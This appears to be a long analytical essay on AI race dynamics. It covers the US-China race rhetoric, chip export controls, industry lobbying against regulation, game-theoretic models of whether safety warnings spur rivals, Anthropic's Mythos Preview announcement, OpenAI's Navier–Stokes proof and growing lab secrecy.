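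The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission went furthest, recommending a Manhattan Project-like programme to acquire AGI in its 2024 report to Congress. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how the government could run and protect such a programme, explains that people in Silicon Valley had discussed the idea for years. The idea reached a wider public through Aschenbrenner's essays in June 2024, five months before the commission adopted it. The commission can only advise Congress, so its recommendation shows how far the race claim had spread, but not how much the government was willing to spend.

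In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, "Winning the Race". It describes a contest for "global dominance" in which whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain economic and military benefits. This race is for market position and military strength, and it doesn't depend on AGI. The plan mainly proposed removing regulations, building data centres faster and having the government, especially the Pentagon, buy more AI. Removing regulations requires no research funding, so the plan could greatly affect AI companies without giving them much public money.

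### Altman's pitch to intelligence officials

The New Yorker has reported that from 2017 onward, Altman repeatedly warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to keep up. Futurism's *Mutual AI Destruction*, which summarises the reporting, adds that when officials pressed Altman for a source, he answered, "I've heard things." One official looked into the claim and concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that intelligence agencies found no evidence of the Chinese programme.

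The official's quoted words don't quite establish that Altman made the whole thing up, which is how Futurism reads them. Altman may have believed a rumour or exaggerated the plan that China published that year, and intelligence agencies can miss a secret programme. Still, he cited the project to ask for billions and offered no source for it, so the officials had good reason to be sceptical. Altman had also used the same comparison for his own plans in an email to Musk two years earlier.

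The large sums OpenAI later raised came from Microsoft and other private investors, but Altman kept courting the government. The Japan Times (2025) reported that shortly before Trump's second inauguration, Altman told him in a 25-minute call that the industry would achieve AGI during his presidency. They were preparing an announcement that would put OpenAI at the centre of the new administration's AI agenda. Nobody could check Altman's prediction in January 2025, though officials could at least investigate a claim about a Chinese project in 2017.

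### Chip controls and chip sales

People who want the United States to win a race with China disagree about whether to sell it chips, partly because they disagree about what winning means. Suppose China needs eight years to make chips as good as Nvidia's. If AGI arrives in three years and gives its owner a lasting advantage, export controls will hold China back when it matters most, and that will be worth the lost sales. If AGI is twenty years away, China will have its own chips long before then. The controls might even speed this up, because Chinese companies that can't buy from Nvidia have to buy from Chinese manufacturers.

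The Biden administration came to reason in the first way. Amodei made a similar case in a 2024 essay, proposing that a group of democracies build up AI quickly while restricting their rivals' access to chips. The democracies would then offer authoritarian countries a share of AI's economic benefits if they became democratic. Countries that refused would face a superior military equipped with AI.

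Nvidia called the controls "misguided" and argued that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". An industry council that represents Amazon, Meta and Microsoft also opposed tighter rules. David Sacks argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than to give China a stronger reason to make its own, which fits his view that winning means gaining market share.

The companies' positions also match their interests. Nvidia would like to sell more chips to China, and Anthropic would face weaker competition if Chinese laboratories had fewer of them. The speed at which Chinese manufacturers are catching up would be a better guide to who is right. The estimate that Huawei will fall further behind Nvidia in 2027 suggests that the controls have not yet led to a strong Chinese replacement for Nvidia's chips. But Anthropic, which favours the controls, chose to cite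 that estimate, and Huawei could still catch up later.

### Using China to argue against regulation

Fear of a foreign rival has led Congress to loosen regulation before. In 1984, worried about Japan, it cut by two-thirds the antitrust damages that companies could face for joint research. The change helped a new consortium of American computer companies that wanted to match Japan's cooperation between industry and government.

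The argument about China was in use by 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, testified to the Senate after a scandal over the misuse of users' data. He warned that if America restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, it would fall behind Chinese competitors with different rules.

In 2024 opponents of SB 1047, a California bill, argued that it would help China get ahead in AI. The bill would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, paid for a website telling Californians that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, but his main objection was that it regulated models by their size and cost rather than by how risky their uses were. The veto is therefore weak evidence that the argument about China succeeded.

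On his first day back in office, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, which had required some companies to report on safety. DeepSeek released R1 the same day. Sacks soon said the model proved Trump right, because Biden's order had "hamstrung" American companies without regard to whether China would do the same. But Trump had promised during the campaign to revoke the order, so R1 gave him a new justification for a decision he had already made.

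Industry groups then used the argument to support a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes a trade association leader who called the ban "important in the race against China". A group funded by Meta ran advertisements about protecting America's competitive edge. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything" and get it done. The Senate still voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove the ban from a budget bill.

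The companies kept using the argument about a race with China. In its advice to the White House on the Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and brought it into every proposal, from data centres to government purchases of AI. In August 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz launched a political fund, partly to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". The fund raised over $100 million.

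Some of the policies that came with the race claim seem to have little to do with staying ahead of China. In the Action Plan, for example, the White House called for removing references to climate change, misinformation and diversity from federal AI safety frameworks.

Arbel and Tokson object that the race claim stops people from weighing the costs and benefits of regulation, as they would for drugs or cars. They think an American lead is worth having but can't justify giving up ordinary safeguards, because rivals will always catch up. Their conclusion depends heavily on that prediction. If whoever came first could dominate everyone else permanently, even a careful cost-benefit analysis would put great value on speed. Arbel and Tokson accept that the strongest argument for a lasting lead is that AI could improve itself, but they expect shortages of hardware and electricity to slow the leader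 down.

Even someone who expects a lasting lead would need to know how much a particular rule would delay research. Slogans about China omit the difference between rules that stop research and rules that delay only a public release. A test that stopped all work for a month would use up a sixth of a six-month lead. If the company could continue its research during the test and delay only the release, it might lose some sales but hardly any of its technical lead.

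### Whether the advocates believe it

Many people who warn about China probably mean it. Even Transformer accepts that some are "true believers with legitimate concerns". In January 2025, Axios reporters said their background conversations with senior Biden officials always came back to China. The claim also has support in both parties. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, has warned that if America falls behind on AI "we will fall behind everywhere", and the Republican senator Ted Cruz wants to beat China by out-innovating it.

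Several officials had worried about advanced AI before the subject was profitable. Jason Matheny, whom WIRED credits with helping lay the groundwork for the chip controls, had earlier researched existential risk at Oxford. Think tanks funded by Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, also supported the controls. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is also Transformer's main funder, so it has paid for both the race argument and criticism of it.

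A speaker's sincerity can't settle whether a warning is true or whether it will bring in government money. Cooper didn't believe in the Japanese threat he described, but many members of Congress did, and their belief was enough to secure the funding. A company with selfish reasons to warn about China may still be right. Garvey, who dismissed the Japanese threat as empty, thought in 2018 that the Chinese one might have "some substance behind it". The official who asked Altman for a source was right to do so, because the answer was more useful than a guess about his motives.

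### What governments would have funded anyway

Roland and Shiman trace Strategic Computing to four things that came together in the early 1980s: Kahn believed the technology was ready, Reagan was increasing military spending, Japan had launched its project, and Kahn and Cooper worked well together despite their disagreements. Roland and Shiman do not guess whether the programme would have existed if any one of these had been missing. The AI Now Institute's *AI Nationalisms* (2024) adds that the Pentagon has funded information technology consistently for decades. DARPA would therefore probably have funded a good deal of similar research without Japan, though perhaps not as a single billion-dollar programme.

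Japan probably made more difference in Britain. British AI research had suffered since a damning official review in 1973, and researchers had adopted the name "intelligent knowledge-based systems" to avoid the stigma. Margaret Thatcher's government also disliked subsidising industry, and Georghiou finds it remarkable that it supported a programme on this scale.

It is harder to say how much of the Pentagon's recent increase came from fear of China, because AI improved greatly between 2021 and 2024, and a large organisation with no rival would also have wanted more of it. The chip controls are better evidence that the race claim changed government policy, because they cost American companies sales and make sense only as a way to hold back a rival.

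The race with Japan helped some areas of computing research more than others. Expert systems and parallel computers gained the most at first. When cuts came in 1986, DARPA's research offices lost 27% of their budgets on average, while offices whose work was closer to weapons fared far better. Within Strategic Computing, the annual budget for new computer designs fell from nearly $40 million to about $21 million in one year, and several university projects ended. The AI budget dipped and then rose slightly.

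DARPA had also left computer networking out of the programme at the start, and the National Science Foundation took the lead in that field. In *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book, Bowen points out that Tim Berners-Lee developed the World Wide Web with almost no financial support while Strategic Computing was spending huge sums on AI. He wonders what the programme might have achieved with networking instead. But the web succeeded without DARPA's money, so the comparison mainly shows that officials trying to match Japan had overlooked a technology that would soon matter more than the AI they were racing to build.

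Military uses of AI have clearly gained in the present contest. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth has ordered the armed forces to build AI into a range of their systems. Arbel and Tokson quote his reasoning that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", a position that puts speed ahead of making sure the systems do what people intend.

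## When an announcement spurs rivals and when it deters them

When a laboratory announces progress, its rivals are likely to speed up if they think they can still catch the leader, and to give up if they think they can't and the research is expensive. Drug companies have done both. OpenAI says it started a large effort the same day it heard rumours of an outside breakthrough. The response to Anthropic's warning about its Claude Mythos Preview model is harder to interpret, because OpenAI was already preparing something similar.

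### What a rival learns from news of progress

A rival learns from news of progress that the goal is feasible, which gives it more reason to try. It also learns that it is behind, which makes it less likely to win. The rival may therefore speed up (pursuit) or give up (deterrence).

Suppose the first laboratory to reach some goal earns $100 million and the others earn nothing. Laboratory B can work toward the goal at its planned pace for $10 million, rush for $25 million, or stop. Laboratory A then announces a partial breakthrough.

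| What B believes | Planned pace | Rushing | B's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before the news:** the goal has a 50% chance of being feasible | 40% chance of winning if it is feasible, expected profit $10 million | 60% chance if feasible, expected profit $5 million | Planned pace |
| **After the news:** the goal is feasible and A has a small lead | 20% chance, expected profit $10 million | 45% chance, expected profit $20 million | Rush |
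| **After the news:** the goal is feasible and A has a large lead | 3% chance, expected loss $7 million | 10% chance, expected loss $15 million | Stop |

B learns the same thing about feasibility whether A's lead is small or large. But B is more likely to catch up when the lead is small, so it rushes then and stops when the lead is large.

Deterrence also depends on cost. If rushing cost only $5 million, B would do it even with a 10% chance of winning. Kocourek (2021) concludes in *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race* that a firm gains from revealing a breakthrough only if research is costly and its rival has not already revealed one. When research is cheap, a rival loses little by staying in the race, so the leader can't deter it.

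The value of second place matters too. If B could earn $20 million by finishing second, it would expect a profit of about $12 million from continuing at the planned pace, even against the large lead, so it would have no reason to rush or to stop. AI companies are mostly in this position, because a laboratory with the second-best model can still sell it to many customers. Announcements will therefore probably drive few of them out of the business, unless they come to believe that the winner will take nearly everything.

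Patent law gives companies another reason to publish. *Disclosure and investment as strategies in the patent race* argues that a firm that publishes its findings makes it harder for anyone to patent a small improvement, which lengthens the race. A trailing firm might want a longer race to gain time to catch up, while a leader might want one because the added cost can discourage weaker rivals. Valentine, Zhang and Zheng (2025), in *Strategic Scientific Disclosure*, found that after a 2011 American law began to favour whoever filed for a patent first, firms published more science in the areas where they lagged. A burst of publications therefore doesn't always mean that a firm is ahead.

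### Results, forecasts and promised products

In the example, B believes A's news. How much a real laboratory should believe depends on what its rival has shown. A computer-checked proof is the strongest evidence, because nobody needs to trust the company that found it. Outside tests are also good evidence. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the model outperformed earlier ones, with a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks.

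A laboratory can sometimes withhold a finding for safety and still prove later that it had the finding. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in *Project Glasswing* (2026), it promised to provide cryptographic hashes of software flaws that still needed fixing. A hash is a short code computed from a document, and even a slight change to the document produces a different code. Once Anthropic publishes the details of a flaw, outsiders can compute the hash again and confirm that Anthropic had already written those details down in April.

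A forecast gives rivals much less information. Rival researchers could learn from Altman's forecast of superintelligence in perhaps "a few thousand days" what he believed, or wanted people to believe, but little about whether superintelligence was feasible, since they could already read most of the same research. They might still have reacted if they took the forecast as a sign that OpenAI was about to spend more.

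A company that announces a product it hasn't built knows more about its own work than outsiders do, but it also has more reason to mislead them. If announcements could scare rivals away, every laboratory would claim an unbeatable lead, and the others would soon stop listening. A laboratory that was truly ahead would do better to keep quiet if announcements provoked rivals instead. *Caught up in the AI rat race*, a study of American public companies, calls overstating one's AI investment "AI washing" and understating it "AI hushing". Competition could plausibly encourage either, so a rival can't discount every announcement by the same amount.

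### What drug companies do

Drug development is a good place to study these reactions because American law requires companies to register most clinical trials. Researchers can therefore see when a company began a trial and what its competitors did next.

Zhang (2024), in *Corporate R&D Investments Following Competitors' Voluntary Disclosures*, used data on individual drug projects to study how companies respond when a competitor discloses that it has started an early-phase trial. Companies invested less in the same therapeutic area if the competitor was strong and more if it was weak. The response also depended on the company's own strength and on how relevant the disclosure was to its work.

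This is close to what the example predicts. Companies learn from any competitor's trial that somebody thinks a treatment is promising enough to test on people, but they have a better chance of beating a weak competitor. The evidence is limited because strong companies may choose diseases in which others had poor prospects anyway. Also, starting a trial shows that a company is committed to a drug, but not yet that the drug works.

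From 2007, the United States required drug companies to publish detailed trial results, which allowed researchers to study disclosure that companies had not chosen. Hsu, Lee and colleagues found that companies then suspended significantly more of their ongoing projects. NEOMA, the French business school where Lee works, says the study covered more than 1,000 companies and 6,500 trials between 2002 and 2012. The dropout rate for phase 2 trials, which test whether a drug works and how well patients tolerate it, rose fourfold between 2007 and 2012.

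That is a large increase, but deterrence may not explain all of it. HEC Paris' *Why pharma firms withhold trial results despite regulation* says a company may abandon a trial after several others disclose similar ones, either because a competitor has succeeded and taken the market or because a competitor has failed and the whole approach now looks hopeless. A company that quits after a competitor's failure has learned that the goal may not be feasible, which is the opposite of what it learns from a breakthrough. The financial crisis also fell within those five years and may have led some companies to quit.

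Kao (2022), in *Information Disclosure in the Presence of Competition*, studied the reverse question of how competition affects what companies disclose. The sample was 147,413 pairings of a clinical trial with a disease it addressed, all from trials that started in 2007 or later and finished by 2019. Sponsors reported results to the public registry within two years for only about 30% of these pairings.

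To study cases in which competition rose for reasons unrelated to a company's own trials, Kao used approvals of competitors' drugs under priority review, which the American regulator reserves for drugs likely to be significant improvements. Companies can't predict exactly when these approvals will come. Kao compared the change in reporting after an approval with the change elsewhere, and found that an approval made companies 13% less likely to report their results. From a base of 30%, that would be a drop of about four percentage points. The version published in *Management Science*, *Information Disclosure and Competitive Dynamics*, also gives the 13% figure.

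Kao found little sign that the companies had started running worse or different projects. They seem to have kept quiet mainly so that rivals would not learn from their results, compete harder or challenge their future patents. If so, they behaved as though disclosure would help rivals more than it would discourage them. But Kao measured what companies reported, not what rivals would have done with the information.

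News of a danger can make a competitor more careful instead of faster. In one of Kao's examples, Merck found that its painkiller Vioxx raised the risk of heart attacks, but withheld the finding because it feared an unfavourable comparison with Pfizer's Celebrex. Years later, after 80 million patients had used Vioxx, Merck withdrew it because of its effects on the heart. Pfizer then halted its existing Celebrex trials and turned to checking whether its own drug was safe.

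AI laboratories are probably harder to deter than drug companies. A drug company that meets a strong rival in one disease can move to another, whereas most frontier laboratories are building the same kind of general model for the same customers. Patents can also keep a slower drug company out of a market for years, while the lead in AI has changed hands within months. But if AI that improves AI gave one company a lead that kept growing, its announcements might start to deter rivals, as Zhang found that those of strong drug companies do.

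### Ding's model of safety warnings

A laboratory that discovers a dangerous capability has to consider two audiences. People who can defend against the danger need to hear about it. But competitors may infer that the laboratory has made progress, because advanced models are more likely to have dangerous capabilities. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, analyses this problem as a game between Laboratory A, which may publish a warning, and Laboratory B, which may accelerate its research. It runs in this order:

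1. A privately learns whether it has hard evidence of a danger, whether its own research is advanced, and what a report would cost to prepare. The cost, k, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and C.
2. If A has evidence, it publishes a warning or stays silent. If it has none it must stay silent, because everyone can verify a warning.
3. Defenders respond to a warning, for instance by patching software.
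4. B sees whether A has published a warning, but not whether A is advanced. It keeps to its planned pace or accelerates.

A gains b from publishing, including the value of the protection and any reward for reporting, and loses k. If B accelerates, A loses K_H if A is advanced and a smaller amount, K_L, if it isn't, because an advanced laboratory has a more valuable lead. B gains more from accelerating when A is advanced, but the confirmed danger also increases B's losses from rushing.

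The result depends on two probabilities. Among laboratories with evidence of danger, a share q are advanced. After a warning, B wants to accelerate only if it thinks the chance that A is advanced is at least u. If q is no greater than u, B never accelerates. If q is greater than u, B accelerates after a warning with probability

x = b / b†, or 1 if b is greater than b†

where b† = K_H + (1 − q) × u × (K_H − K_L) / (q − u).

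For example, if q = 0.6, u = 0.4, K_L = 1, K_H = 2 and C = 5, then b† = 2 + (0.4 × 0.4 × 1) / 0.2 = 2.8. Suppose the benefit of publishing, b, is 1.4.

If B never accelerated, advanced and less advanced laboratories would publish equally often. B would then think a warning had a 60% chance of coming from an advanced laboratory, which is above its 40% threshold, so it would want to accelerate. But if B always accelerated, an advanced laboratory would lose 2 in return for a benefit of at most 1.4, so it would never publish. B would know that every warning came from a less advanced laboratory and would have no reason to accelerate. In the only stable outcome, B accelerates after half of all warnings, and advanced laboratories publish just rarely enough that B is indifferent between accelerating and not.

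Now suppose a government wants more warnings and adds a reward of 0.7, which raises b to 2.1.

| | b = 1.4 | b = 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced laboratories with evidence that publish it | 8% | 12% |
| Other laboratories with evidence that publish it | 18% | 27% |
| B's belief, after a warning, that A is advanced | 40% | 40% |
| Chance that B accelerates after a warning | 50% | 75% |
| Chance that a laboratory with evidence publishes and B accelerates | 6% | 13.5% |

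The reward does lead laboratories to publish 50% more warnings. But B also becomes more likely to accelerate after each warning, so total acceleration more than doubles. In this range, total acceleration grows with the square of b.

B's belief stays at 40% because B's own behaviour offsets the reward's effect on it. If B kept accelerating only half the time, the reward would lead enough advanced laboratories to publish warnings that the belief would rise to about 51%, and B would want to accelerate every time. As B accelerates more often, some of those laboratories go silent again, until the belief returns to 40%. An official who checked only the published warnings would find them still accurate and still from the same mix of laboratories, and could easily miss that the reward had intensified the race.

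The value of the extra warnings depends on how much they protect people. Ding illustrates the model by assuming that the defenders' response to a warning cuts the chance of an accident by three percentage points and that acceleration by B adds four. With those figures, each warning in the example above reduces the risk by one point on average when b is 1.4, because B accelerates half the time. When b is 2.1, the two effects cancel exactly, so the government would have paid for 50% more warnings and lost the whole safety benefit.

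Ding shows that this can't happen without an outside reward if A would suffer in the accident and gains nothing from publishing except protection against it. A would then publish only if the protection outweighed the extra danger from B. A modest reward can still reduce risk if A has little to lose in an accident, because A would otherwise publish too rarely. Bobtcheff, Lévy and Mariotti (2025), in *Information Disclosure in Preemption Races*, also favour a moderate subsidy, but for a different setting, in which firms compete to be first to invest in a risky project.

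In Ding's model, a confidential channel works better than a larger reward. If laboratories can also report to defenders without B finding out, advanced laboratories move some of their reports to that channel. In Ding's illustration, B then accelerates after 8% of public warnings instead of 61%, and the reduction in accident risk is more than six times as large. This assumes that nothing leaks. If every laboratory were forced to publish, B in the worked example would believe that 60% of warnings came from advanced laboratories and would accelerate after all of them.

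Ding deduces these results from assumptions and doesn't test them on data. B's belief stays exactly constant only if B has a single known threshold. If rivals differ in what acceleration would cost them, the belief rises somewhat with the reward, but warnings and acceleration still increase together. The assumption that B can catch up matters more. If A's lead were insurmountable, news of A's progress would discourage B, and advanced laboratories would have a reason to publish more often. Every laboratory could also stay silent because it expects any warning to provoke pursuit, but only when b is no larger than K_L, and Ding gives technical reasons to think this outcome would not last.

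### Anthropic's warning about Mythos Preview

Ding opens with a real warning, Anthropic's announcement on 7 April 2026 that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic gave access to the model only to a group of launch partners and more than 40 other organisations, so that they could fix their software, and offered them up to $100 million in usage credits.

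In the model, B has to guess from a warning whether A is advanced. Anthropic's rivals hardly needed to guess, because the company also published test results that showed Mythos Preview well ahead of its previous best model. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic described Mythos Preview's capabilities in a 244-page document, the first it had published for a model it wasn't selling. Google, a direct competitor, was one of the launch partners. So if rivals sped up, we couldn't tell whether they were reacting to the danger Anthropic disclosed or to the test results.

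OpenAI's visible response came a week later, on 14 April. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), it extended a programme for security professionals to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of an existing model that refuses fewer security requests. The programmer Simon Willison described this as "OpenAI's answer to Claude Mythos" in a blog post of the same title that day.

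OpenAI had started the programme in February, although the timing makes it natural to read it as a response to Anthropic's announcement. On the day of that announcement, Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI was finalising a model similar to Mythos for a small set of companies, so the announcement can't have prompted OpenAI to begin this work. Two days later, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) called the model a product with advanced cybersecurity capabilities.

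OpenAI might have reacted to earlier news. According to *Anthropic Myth(OS)* (2026), a set of briefing slides, Anthropic accidentally exposed internal documents and Fortune reported on the model on 26 March. That would have given OpenAI 19 days to react instead of seven, which is perhaps long enough to adjust an existing model and bring forward a launch. But the Fortune report still came after the February programme.

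The two companies may also have reached the same point independently. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* notes that models already had sophisticated hacking abilities throughout 2025, and that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 was a notable jump in February 2026. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that by June sceptics were pointing out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cybersecurity tests. This is good evidence that rivals could catch up with Anthropic, but not that the announcement made OpenAI hurry, since OpenAI might have got there by June at its planned pace.

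In a podcast interview later that April, Altman called Anthropic's presentation "fear-based marketing". Ding takes the remark as a sign that a competitor can read a safety warning as an advertisement for technical progress. But a competitor has less reason to try to match an announcement the more it dismisses it as marketing.

Ding concludes that public records can't establish whether Anthropic changed OpenAI's release schedule. Finding out would require comparing OpenAI's plans for training and computing power from before the news with what it did afterwards. It would also require distinguishing pursuit, in Ding's sense, from giving more defenders access to a model. Wider access for defenders does not in itself bring dangerous capabilities forward, so most of what OpenAI announced on 14 April would not count as pursuit even if Anthropic had prompted all of it.

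### OpenAI and the Navier–Stokes problem

OpenAI has been much more open about what set off its work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether the equations allow a smoothly moving fluid to reach infinite speed in a finite time. The question is one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a reward of $1 million. In September 2026 OpenAI proved that they do, for a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth external force.

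OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the sequence of events:

- **28 August:** OpenAI began training a new internal model, which soon did unusually well on its tests, including in mathematics.
- **1 September:** It heard rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium Prize Problems, and set the model to work on all the open ones.
- **5 September:** The model produced the proof, about 88 hours after the first agents started.
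- **6 September:** OpenAI finished checking the proof by computer and contacted the mathematicians it believed were behind the rumours.
- **8 September:** It published the result.

The group of agents that found the proof had around 10,000 copies of the model working at once. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that solving the problem cost "millions of dollars", which is more than the prize. OpenAI doesn't intend to claim the prize.

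The rumour was partly wrong. It concerned Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University. OpenAI believed they had solved Navier–Stokes until it contacted them and learned that they had solved only a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. After reacting to the rumour, OpenAI solved Navier–Stokes itself.

OpenAI began work even though it believed somebody else had already won, which should have deterred it in a contest that only the first solver can win. It probably had two reasons. It could test the rumour in days, at a small cost for a company of its size, and it stood to gain even from a second proof because it wanted to show what its new model could do. Altman explained, "We were curious if ours could do it too." The rumour suggested that AI might be able to solve such problems, and that possibility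 was almost as interesting to OpenAI even if it came second.

This is a much better example of pursuit than the Mythos episode, because OpenAI itself cites the rumours as a reason for starting. But it also cites the sudden improvement in its own model, and a company with a new model that excelled at mathematics would probably have tried it on famous problems before long. The rumours may therefore have affected when OpenAI started and how ambitious its first targets were more than whether it tried at all.

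They also don't explain why OpenAI concentrated on Navier–Stokes, which it did after nearly 100 agents had solved a different version of the Euler problem in about 50 hours. OpenAI took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, moved agents over from the other problems and gave them the Euler solution to build on. By then it was responding to its own progress as well as to what it had heard about others.

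Buckmaster disputes part of this account. He questioned whether OpenAI had rushed into a line of research it had learned about from the pair's work and, according to Scientific American, claims that word of their method had reached the company. OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before the pair released it. It could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, but thought this unlikely. Altman wrote that the approaches appear to be different. On both accounts, OpenAI started because of news about somebody else. If Buckmaster is right, it learned something about how to solve the problem as well as that it could be solved, and the episode is partly a case of copying.

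Generalising from this to the race toward AGI would be risky. OpenAI could start work on a mathematical problem within hours using a model it already had, whereas a laboratory responding to a rival's new model may need months of training and billions of dollars of computing power. OpenAI also had a success to report. A laboratory that ignored a rumour, or tried for four days and failed, would have had little reason to tell anyone, so published cases can't show how often such rumours prompt a laboratory to try.

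## How competition changes what laboratories keep secret

Competition has made the leading American laboratories more secretive about how they build their models. Several companies that trail them give their models away, partly because they have less to protect. Laboratories also cite misuse and national security as reasons for secrecy. One decision to withhold something can address both concerns and also protect a competitive lead, so it takes some work to find out which reasons mattered.

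### What a laboratory can hide, and why

| Information | Who could exploit it | Usual reasons for hiding it |
|---|---|---|
| **Training methods** | Rivals with enough compute to use them | Commercial advantage, state security |
| **Training data** | Rivals, and copyright owners considering a lawsuit | Commercial advantage, legal risk |
| **Compute** | Rivals trying to guess the laboratory's plans | Commercial advantage |
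| **Weights** (a model's trained parameters) | Anyone able to run the model | Commercial advantage, misuse, state security |
| **Abilities of unreleased models** | Rivals, and hackers if the details include software flaws | Commercial advantage, misuse |
| **Safety findings** | Attackers, critics and rivals' sales teams | Misuse, embarrassment, competition law |

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) separates two of the reasons for secrecy. Some information could help malicious actors, and some, "like compute or training information", is commercially sensitive. Companies are often less clear about their reasons, but their behaviour gives some clues to them.

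A method for training frontier models is of little use to a criminal without a data centre, so a laboratory that hides it is probably worried about rivals or foreign governments. An American laboratory worried only about foreign governments could share the method with another American laboratory that had equally good security, but there is little sign of this happening.

How long secrecy lasts depends on the reason for it. A software flaw is dangerous until people patch it, and Anthropic promised to publish details of the flaws that Mythos Preview found once they were fixed. Laboratories have a commercial reason to keep a discovery secret until rivals work it out for themselves.

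A company that keeps information secret because it fears misuse or competition can still show it to a regulator in confidence. If it refuses, it may be afraid of a leak, or of what the regulator would conclude.

Safety findings are a special case because laboratories would often gain from sharing them. Felstead writes that they could usefully tell each other about incidents and near misses, among other things, so that one company need not repeat another's mistake. But American competition law can treat exchanges of sensitive information between rivals as a step toward collusion. Felstead argues that fear of an antitrust case may deter laboratories from sharing, even if that fear is unfounded.

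### From OpenAI's founding promise to the GPT-4 report

When OpenAI launched in December 2015, it said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. The founders privately expected this to change. In a January 2016 email that OpenAI later made public, Ilya Sutskever told Musk and others that it would make sense to be less open as they got closer to building AI. He worried that somebody unscrupulous with a lot of hardware could use published work to build an unsafe system. In the meantime, he expected openness to help with recruitment, so even at the start it was partly a way to compete for staff.

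In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI said it expected to publish less. It gave safety and security as the reasons and did not list protecting a commercial lead. Its 2020 paper on GPT-3 still gave the model's size, training compute and data mix.

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, published in March 2023, left out the model's size, hardware, training data, computing power and training method. It cited both "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that month that competition was the more pressing reason at the time, though safety would matter more later, and that OpenAI had been wrong to share so much in the past. The report's contents fit this ranking, since OpenAI withheld figures that would have interested Google but included a long account of harmful answers that testers had drawn from early versions of GPT-4,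 which might have interested people looking for ways to misuse it.

Google had reason to regret that its researchers published the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, in 2017. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun to hold back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months and to require more approvals before publication. One researcher there could not imagine the company releasing the transformer paper now. The delay looks commercial, because six months would do little to make a dangerous method safer but could protect a lead in a fast-moving market. The newspaper also reported that DeepMind had stopped a paper that made its Gemini model look bad beside OpenAI's. If so, the company was also protecting its reputation, and it withheld a finding that would have taught rivals little about building models. DeepMind replied that its teams could still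 publish.

### What the transparency scores measure

Stanford researchers have scored companies three times on the Foundation Model Transparency Index. A company gets one point for each of 100 indicators that its disclosures satisfy. The indicators cover what goes into a model, the model itself and what happens after its release. Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that in 2023 ten companies scored an average of 37, with a high of 54 and a low of 12.

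*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that companies' average transparency score rose to 58 in 2024 and fell to 40 in 2025. Companies were most secretive about their training data, training compute, and how people used their models after release.

The fall partly reflects a harder test. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* explains that in 2025 the researchers added new indicators, made several others stricter, and scored DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney for the first time, so the 18-point drop can't all be attributed to greater secrecy. Comparing companies within one edition avoids this problem. IBM came first in 2025 with 95 points, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The members of the Frontier Model Forum, which include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, finished around the middle. IBM sells AI to businesses and is not trying to build the most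 capable model, so it has less to lose by explaining how it trains its models. But xAI's low score shows that the leaders are not the most secretive companies.

Between the first two editions, the scores of the eight companies that appeared in both rose by 19 points on average, but OpenAI's rose by only one.

A company can release its models' weights and still score poorly on transparency. Meta's transparency score fell from 60 to 31 between 2024 and 2025 and Mistral's from 55 to 18, according to AlgeriaTech's *The Most Capable Models Are Now the Most Opaque*, although both companies were known for models that anyone could download. Weights let people run and modify a model, but they don't reveal what data or how much compute the company used to train it.

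### What Anthropic removed from METR's report

In its November 2026 assessment of Anthropic's pace, METR said that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it had removed confidential details that could "accelerate other AI developers". Bot Mutiny lists the redacted material as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. This would plausibly help rivals, since a laboratory that knew where Anthropic had got stuck could avoid the same problems.

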